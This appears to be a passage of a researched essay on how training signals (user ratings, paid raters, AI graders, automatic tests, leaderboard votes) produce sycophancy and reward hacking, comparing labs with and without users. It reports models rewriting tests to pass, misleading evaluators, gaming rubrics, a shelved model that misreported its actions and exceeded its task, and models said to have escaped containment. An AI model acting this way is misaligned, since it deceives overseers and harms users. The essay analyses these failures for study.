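Commercial pressure was growing at the same time. According to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

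By December the alert was a "code red", the highest of three levels (Jacobs, 2025, *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*). Altman's memo to staff asked for improvements to ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues took this to mean relying more on the kind of training data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. They also report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of its effects. Their reading of the memo is plausible, but better use of a signal could also mean filtering it or giving it less weight in sensitive conversations.

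Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that the memo also said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, as the public voting site Chatbot Arena was then called. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters there lean towards the more agreeable answer. Trying to win more votes there would therefore push a model somewhat towards agreeing with users, even if OpenAI stopped training on its own users' ratings.

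In February 2026 Altman told staff in a message that ChatGPT was again growing by over 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* (2026). He did not explain why, and OpenAI had released new models in the meantime, so the growth is not evidence that the company had gone back to rewarding flattery.

### Retirement and the lawsuits

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that use had fallen and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Decoder, officials had also said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people had signed petitions against the decision. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, called the model's removal "evil" and said that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide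 one night in April.

Some users tried to build replacements for GPT-4o by training other models on its answers, which they could still get through OpenAI's API. If they succeeded, habits GPT-4o learned from millions of users could persist in models that OpenAI does not control.

On the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Silberling (2026) wrote in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. This is consistent with the rollback having left much of the flattery in place. It doesn't show how much the April reward signal had added, because OpenAI had withdrawn HH, the April update, nine months earlier and the name GPT-4o covers many versions.

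More lawsuits have been filed since then. A California judge consolidated 13 of them in early 2026, and by June that proceeding included at least 18. Florida also sued in June, the first state to do so. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week, but the allegation concerns the original launch in May 2024, almost a year before HH.

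Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls and break reminders. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations. "Engineered" could mean that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT agreeable, or that it rewarded what users liked and got agreeableness without aiming for it, as OpenAI says happened in April 2025.

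Investigators may be able to find out more than outsiders have. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user engagement and retention, its models and their sycophancy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). Because OpenAI often tests small training changes separately before combining them, it may still have a version of GPT-4o with only the new rating signal, another with only the memory changes and another with only the fresher data. OpenAI approved those changes without testing for sycophancy, but it could test any saved versions now. Measuring the effect of the ratings in combination with the other changes would take one more training run, using HH's full recipe without the ratings.

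## Failures produced by a laboratory's own training signals

If OpenAI had left users' ratings out of the April 2025 update, its other reward signals would still have shaped GPT-4o. Companies create many such signals without users. They pay people to judge answers, write programs that check code, have one model grade another's work, and train models on text that models wrote. The amplification formula applies to any score, whether or not users contributed to it.

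### A reward for nerdiness

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, the company did not find this especially alarming.

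The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and both staff and users noticed. A second analysis traced most of them to Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which could account for some of this without any training. To look for a cause in training, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare responses that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Shapira and colleagues' theorem uses the same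 kind of comparison to predict whether training will increase or reduce a behaviour, but OpenAI made the comparison only after the habit had spread. OpenAI has not said how much higher the scores were or why the reward signal favoured those words.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely elsewhere. The same proportional rise can be much harder to see outside the original setting. In an invented example, training triples mentions from 8 to 24 per 1,000 Nerdy responses and from 0.1 to 0.3 per 1,000 others. Someone who tested only ordinary ChatGPT would probably miss the change.

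OpenAI describes a loop of five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. The company uses answers written by the model as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Those examples make the model still more likely to use the word.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

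OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI instructed the model in Codex to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The habit's survival fits the five-step loop, but the reused text may not be the only cause, because GPT-5.5's training may also have included the Nerdy reward. OpenAI has not published an ablation run that separates the two.

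Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users' ratings were part of this reward, though users' complaints helped reveal the problem by prompting the first check. The reward served a product feature, so a laboratory without customers might never have built it. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, in which case training amplified an existing disposition.

### Evaluators who were easier to mislead

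Training on human judgement can make a model's mistakes harder to spot, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each reading question, the model had to choose between two possible answers and argue for its choice.

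People judged whether the models' answers were right before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers recruited 35 freelancers through Upwork to judge the arguments and ten students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements and did not tell them which version of the model they were judging.

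The researchers trained the reading model with one of two reward models. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments by people who had no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

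| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, recruited evaluators | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

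Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' correctness barely changed. In the first case, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin, although the study counted unsure evaluators as rejecting the model's answer. The programming result is the least certain, because it comes from ten people and only just reaches statistical significance.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less. This suggests that the fault came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. The fault is an example of feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by influencing or misleading raters instead of serving them.

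When the trained reading model defended a wrong answer, it made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

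The first reward came from evaluators whom researchers had recruited, the second from the public, and the third from a program. Approval of wrong outputs rose with all three, by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points respectively, so the effect did not depend on users supplying the judgements. It still occurred when the original raters had unlimited time.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary rewards, although a similar detector had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. A developer who tests a detector only on deliberately planted faults may therefore overestimate how well it finds faults that training produces by accident.

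### Tests that a model can rewrite

A confident argument has no effect on a program that checks answers, but the program may still have a loophole. Researchers can measure how often a model uses the loophole if they also know the true answer. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that allows this measurement, based on the arithmetic game Countdown. For example, given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 38, the model could write 3 + 5 × 7.

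The model received two files, one containing the puzzle and the other a test of the solution. It earned the reward whenever the test passed. But it could edit both files, so it could also make the test pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate check, which played no part in training, recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Six improved at the puzzles, while two learned to cheat. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually cheated in about 60% of its attempts, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

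The researchers then tried a common extra step, supervised fine-tuning on solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it occasionally tampered with the test without being asked. The researchers kept every solution that passed, as companies often do, which left the cheats in because they passed too. Fewer than 200 of the remaining 15,599 examples, about 1.2%, were cheats.

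The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then made cheating common in several of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been honest without these examples, cheated in 96.3% of its attempts in the final evaluation, nearly always by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had done. Llama 3.1 8B saw the same examples and almost never cheated, so the outcome also depends on the model.

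Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ablation that most investigations of released chatbots lack. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles. The examples had not made cheating common without reinforcement learning either, so in this model it took both the examples and reinforcement learning with the loophole.

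The tendency also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The researchers showed the models a few of the tests for each problem and hid the rest, then used an AI monitor to flag solutions that just returned the answers the visible tests expected. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after training on the puzzles, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These rates are uncertain because the monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges. Returning expected answers differs from rewriting a test, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than one way of cheating.

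Several remedies reduced cheating on the puzzles to below 20% but had different side effects. A strict instruction against tampering stopped the model from solving puzzles at all. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes that instruction afterwards. It nearly eliminated cheating in use but set back honest solving for part of the training.

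Subtracting a penalty from the reward for cheating worked better. With a penalty p, a cheat receives a reward of 1 − p, while an honest attempt receives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Cheating therefore still has the higher expected reward on any puzzle that the model would solve honestly less than 1 − p of the time, which is a quarter of the time at the largest penalty tested, 0.75. Penalties nevertheless reduced cheating while honest solving continued to improve, and on HumanEval the cheating rate fell from 38% to as low as 15%. Penalties require detecting tampering, which is simple in this task because any change to the files shows up. Removing the cheating examples before training gave the best results, but it required checking every example against the true answer.

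These models were small, and the cheating was obvious to anyone who looked at the files. In an earlier study that Khalifa and colleagues describe, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini at first rewrote grading scripts openly. Under stronger optimisation pressure, it still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

Checking every answer exactly also lets researchers compare different kinds of faulty grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model against seven graders, each with a fault at one known stage. An exact grader scores the same answers, so the researchers can see how much the faulty score differs from the true one at each training step.

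### AI graders with checklists

For many questions, such as what to do about a persistent cough, no program can check the whole answer. Developers may instead give an AI grader a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. The grader marks each item as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of items met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. On a sample of answers produced before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The stronger grader agreed on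 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the model's new credit all three judges rejected. Under the weak grader, the grader's own scores kept rising after the judges' scores had levelled off, and the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Some of this increase may come from items that gained and lost credit by chance, since these make up more of the new credit once real progress slows. But an independent medical benchmark showed the same problem. The model's score on it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

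Many of the mistaken credits involved partial answers. For example, if a rubric item required an answer to give a medicine's maximum dose and tell patients to take it with food, the weak grader might credit an answer that mentioned only the food. Other mistaken credits went to claims that the answer had only implied, or to text on roughly the right topic. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many. Its rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

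A company without three expensive judges could look for a warning in the model's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were under the model with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together as the model learned to meet the rubric unprompted. This measure closely followed the judges' scores and stopped improving at about the same time. The reward could not be used as a warning in this way, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

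A second problem lay in the rubrics, and better grading did not solve it. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger grader, the three judges preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

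About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were correct or on leaving something out. A model could therefore gain more by adding material than by checking it, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not try changing the weights to see if that would prevent the problem. AI judges, not people, compared the overall quality of the answers. Patients might mind the extra length less than the judges did, though they would have no reason to want the extra errors.

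### Training a model to agree with itself

Some training methods use the model's own answers in place of outside judgements. Consistency training teaches a model, sometimes through rewards, to give similar answers to related prompts or to settle on one of several answers it has written. In one version, the model writes three answers and trains on the one it assigned the highest average probability. In another, it writes a draft, improves it and trains on the improved version. These methods avoid the cost of labelling answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

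Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven of these methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave open models a known fault through fine-tuning, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. To produce sycophancy, for example, they trained models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. They then checked whether the model would confirm a wrong answer, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

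Despite the paper's title, consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on bad examples in one field, in 72%. It reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually increased it. Results for reliance on misleading patterns in the data were evenly split.

One method trained models to have similar internal activity whether or not the prompt contained a cue for misbehaviour, such as the user's own answer. It reduced reward hacking by an average of 55.2 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 18.8, even though earlier researchers had used it to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that the method extends a model's behaviour without the cue to prompts that contain it, and that the earlier models usually answered well without the cue, while their own were often already sycophantic.

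The rise in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained before the researchers added the fault, but the average change was −0.2 points in models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Released chatbots are closer to the instruction-trained models, so the result matters most to developers who apply consistency training early.

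The cause is only partly clear. In most cases, Africa and Mani found only a weak relation between an answer's score and how often it showed the fault, so choosing answers by score cannot explain most of the changes. As a control, they trained models on one of their own answers to each prompt, with no selection or revision. This still reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points but lowered sycophancy by only 0.7. Choosing the most probable answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. Training on self-written text therefore seems enough to reduce reward hacking, while choosing or revising that text appears to increase sycophancy.

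Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is uniform. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. Selecting answers with an outside reward model also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy, so this difference is not limited to selection by self-agreement. The researchers introduced all these faults deliberately, and naturally occurring ones may respond differently.

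A developer who measured only the intended improvement could also miss a new problem. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Votes on Chatbot Arena fall between user feedback and a laboratory's own signals. The voters are members of the public, but they compare anonymous models on a test site, and some of those models have not been released. Even a company with no product of its own can use the votes to select or train a model.

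*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena and found that the site allowed some companies to test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though they disclose this and also tested the effect of private testing with Cohere's own models.

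Two identical submissions of one Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company could gain several places by publishing the copy that happened to score higher. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Choosing the copy of a model that scored highest by luck raises the published score without changing how the model behaves, but choosing between versions that really differ can make a trait more common. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 versions is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of five. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the winner's lead is real. The company then releases a model that is better at whatever wins votes, which Bhattacharjee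 and colleagues found includes being agreeable.

Companies can also train on Arena data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena comparisons. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the 30% copy and 49.9% for the 70% copy. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

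Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test instead of improving generally. Some of their other findings support this interpretation. For instance, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. But a model can get better at answering open-ended questions without learning the facts that MMLU tests, so the flat scores don't prove that the gain came only from overfitting. The experiment also did not measure sycophancy or any other fault.

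*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding from the same study that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's outputs are to typical users on typical queries. The study's findings on private testing and access to data do not establish this. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports it more directly, because training with a reward model built from Arena votes made wrong answers more convincing.

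## Would a laboratory without users avoid these failures?

A laboratory without users would avoid failures that come from learning what particular users reward, but it would still have other proxy failures because it would have to train its models on some kind of score. For example, it could not have trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings, but it could easily have given a model the goblin habit. Whether it could find its failures without releasing anything depends on the kind of failure.

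### The case for staying out of the market

The best-known attempt at a laboratory without users is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it intends to build safe superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual tasks) without selling weaker systems first. The company says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

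In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Patel asked why this would be better than releasing a series of gradually stronger models. Sutskever answered that companies in the market have to join a "rat race", which exposes them to difficult trade-offs. He also said that a product needs a large staff and takes up much of a company's research. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first.

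OpenAI's experience supports this argument. The company counted return visits in favour of HH, its flattering April update, and later brought back GPT-4o because customers protested. A laboratory with no customers has no return visits to reward. If it finds that a training signal encourages flattery, it can drop the signal without losing revenue, and it has no users to protest when it retires a model.

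Such a laboratory would also have no individual users for a model to learn about. The model that Williams and colleagues trained used background notes to identify the 2% of users who were gameable. They point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its gaming to that person. If 2% of raters were gameable and the model couldn't tell which, a harmful reply would raise the model's average reward only if it gained more than 49 times as much from a gameable rater as it lost with any other.

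Anonymity gives much less protection against weaknesses that most judges share. Nearly everyone struggles to check an argument about a long passage in three minutes, so the model that Wen and colleagues trained could mislead its evaluators without any information about them as individuals.

Having no users also does not protect a laboratory that trains with simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did. A laboratory without customers has more reason than most to simulate long conversations if it wants its model to handle them.

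### Investors in place of customers

When the founders announced SSI, Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear how they would pay the bills and earn a return for investors. Seventeen months later, Sutskever told Patel that the company was focusing on research and that the way to make money would become clear.

SSI had raised $3 billion by then. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in the company and agreed to give it access to about ten times as much computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI had not yet released any notable models or research papers. Singh cites *The Economist*'s figures of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment and $8 billion for SSI's total funding.

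A laboratory without users may still have investors who want results. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, from late August 2026, says that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One backer, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said that a first language model would arrive by early the following week. In October, Singh still named SSI as a prominent example of well-funded new laboratories with few commercial products.

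The claim about pressure has no named source, so it is weak evidence, but such pressure is plausible. NVIDIA says it entered the partnership after obtaining rare access to SSI's closely guarded research. If backers decide whether to invest after seeing results, staff have a reason to prefer methods that produce impressive results early. Pressure from backers gives much less detailed feedback than a million daily ratings, and it would not teach a model how to keep a lonely person talking. It could still lead a company to release a model too soon, or to dismiss a fault that its demonstrations don't show.

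### Proxies that need no users

Sutskever himself described to Patel a proxy failure that involves no user ratings. He was puzzled that models do well on difficult evaluations and then fail at simple repairs. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer points that out, the model apologises and brings back the first.

One of his explanations was that the teams who invent reinforcement learning tasks at companies want the model to look good at release, so they take ideas from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to. Patel suggested that in that case the researchers were the ones doing the reward hacking.

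Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and he and Patel expected that student to have the better career. The explanation is a conjecture, based partly on what Sutskever hears about other companies, but it matches Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that a model's rubric scores kept rising after its real progress had stopped.

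A laboratory with no launch date has less reason to polish its evaluation scores, but it relies on them more because it has little other evidence. Programmers discovered the trouble with bugs by using released models for real work. User ratings may be a poor reward, but real use is still a valuable check on whether the other rewards are working.

Without that check, a rare failure can stay hidden for a long time. Globes reports that SSI has over 50 employees. If 50 people each had 20 conversations with a model every day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about once every 100 days. A laboratory can generate millions of conversations by having models talk to each other, but simulated users behave only in ways that their designers or the models came up with.

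Other companies' users could still influence the laboratory's model, which may train on text from chatbots that learned from those users.

### Comparing the sources of judgement

A laboratory that does without user feedback has to rely more on paid raters, AI graders and automatic tests.

| | Users' ratings and return visits | Paid raters | AI graders | Automatic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the judgement? | Usually the person who asked the question | Hired people, often following guidelines | Another model, often following a rubric | A program that staff or a model wrote |
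| Can the model tell who is judging? | Often, from the conversation or stored memories | Rarely, but it can learn weaknesses that raters share | It needn't, because the same grader has the same quirks every time | It needn't, and it can sometimes read or edit the test |
| How much data is there? | A great deal, though few users rate an answer | As much as the company will pay for | As much as its computers can produce | The same, but only for tasks with checkable answers |
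| How late does harm show? | Often after the rating, sometimes by months | The rater may never see it | Only when someone checks the grader | At once if a separate check exists, otherwise in use |
| Who profits from a high score? | The company, if pleased users stay and pay | Staff whose model looks better, and raters if their pay depends on approval | Staff whose model looks better | Staff whose model looks better |
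| How easily can someone audit it? | With difficulty, because the conversations are private and only the user knows the facts | Fairly easily, by asking a second rater | Easily, by regrading answers with stronger models | Most easily, by reading the test and checking the true answer |

User feedback does worst on targeting and auditing, but unlike the other signals, it can reflect what happened after someone followed the advice. A user might take a medicine on bad advice and could report the result if the company asked a month later, while a paid rater who approved the same advice would have no result to report. Companies lose most of this advantage by collecting a thumbs-up within seconds of the answer.

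Automatic tests look safest in the table, but they cover the fewest situations. To train a model to advise a grieving person, a laboratory without users has to use paid raters or AI graders, and both have rewarded answers that looked better than they were.

A laboratory without users isn't free of self-interest either. An engineer whose project continues only if a score goes up has a reason not to look too closely at how the model raised it. Both a laboratory and a company with users can reduce this problem by having a separate team audit the scores.

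### Learning from release

OpenAI releases models step by step, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explains that it was so cautious with GPT-2, an early language model, because it then expected very capable AI to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so developers can learn from what goes wrong with one how to make the next one safe.

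Patel put the same argument to Sutskever. Planes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. Patel thought both had improved mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of another field of engineering that had made its products safer mainly by thinking about safety, and he saw no reason for AI to be different.

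Patel's examples support watching how people use a product, which is different from training on what they like. Investigators study a plane's wreckage and recorders to find out why it crashed, not to make its design more pleasing to passengers. A crash is also easy to recognise, whereas someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may see nothing to report. The argument is therefore strongest for failures that users notice and dislike, and weakest for the kind that training on their approval tends to create.

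It also assumes that mistakes are small enough to survive and that developers learn from each one before the next system arrives. Critics of the industry's pace doubt the second assumption. *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (CityNews, 2026) reports that in September 2026 people within the industry were calling for slower progress so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman was among them, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). A company may believe that releases teach it how to make the next model safe and still release models faster than it can learn from them.

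Lessons from one system also will not always apply to the next. Sutskever told Patel that current methods would make some further progress and then stall, and that nobody yet knew how to build what comes after. If SSI finds a very different method, years of experience with today's chatbots may be little help in predicting how its model will behave. That would make the model's first release riskier and early, limited experience with it more valuable.

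Sutskever has moved some way towards OpenAI's position. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". He said the plan could change if superintelligence took a long time to build, or if SSI decided that the world benefits from having the most powerful AI in use. Even with a straight shot, he expected to release the system gradually, so the open question was what to release first. He also said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance".

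His main reason differs from OpenAI's and Patel's. He thinks people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine very powerful AI until they see it, and that essays about it are no substitute. He predicts that once people see it, companies will become much more careful and governments will want to act. A carefully supervised demonstration might have the same effect without putting the system into millions of private conversations, though it would reveal fewer faults.

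When asked what set SSI apart, he named its technical approach. He didn't present its distance from the market as its main safeguard. Much of the approach concerns generalisation, or how well what models learn carries over to new situations. He wondered whether failures to learn human values, and to pursue them reliably, are really failures of generalisation. If so, a model that generalised better might use an imperfect score to infer what its trainers meant, instead of learning to exploit the score. He admitted that nobody can yet say whether it would.

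### Stopping a model before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when doing so could create safety risks.

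The tests found serious faults in a model that had never reached the public. According to CityNews, OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about Astra, and the company held the model back one day before its annual developer conference. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had launched HH despite some testers' unease. Holding Astra back counts against the idea that a company with customers will always release. The decision may have been easier because OpenAI had other things to announce, including a smaller upgrade called GPT-6.1 Sol and a line of AI agents.

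A laboratory without users might not have found the same faults. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, and it has years of experience with what goes wrong when people use its models. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations but does not identify them, so outsiders can't tell whether the designers of those evaluations drew on users' complaints. OpenAI could also have learned what to test from incidents that didn't involve users.

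The Free Press Journal reports that since July, two OpenAI models have escaped containment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that another has accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system. A laboratory that trains AI agents can therefore harm outsiders before it has any customers.

Astra's faults were also well suited to internal testing. If a model runs ten commands and reports eight, staff can compare its report with the log. They can also set the limits of a task in advance and count how often the model crosses them. Flattery can't be checked against a log, because judging whether praise is excessive requires an opinion of the work. Judging whether a long friendship with a chatbot has done harm may take months. Success with Astra is therefore good evidence that laboratories can catch false reports and overreach,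 but weaker evidence that they can catch sycophancy or emotional dependence.

If OpenAI withholds a model, it can't learn from that model what its tests missed. A laboratory can still estimate how many faults it missed, without a release, by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it found the same share of all the faults, its 10 are half of the total, so there are 20. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves 4. But teams in the same laboratory tend to find and miss many of the same faults, so the estimate comes out too low. If nobody on either team thinks to discuss a marriage with the model for two hours, the calculation won't show that they left out that test.

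The cause of Astra's faults is unclear. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. According to NDTV Profit, she also said that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Training that rewards finished tasks could make a model both more persistent and more likely to overreach, if it sometimes finishes by doing things it had no permission to do. In that case OpenAI's own rewards would have created the overreach, and a laboratory without users could have made the same mistake. Users might still have influenced the training, for instance if their complaints about lazy models had persuaded staff to reward persistence.

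Jain told the *Journal* that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A laboratory that never releases anything has no check before release, so it would need to set a similar bar for internal use, before giving a model access to its code and computers.

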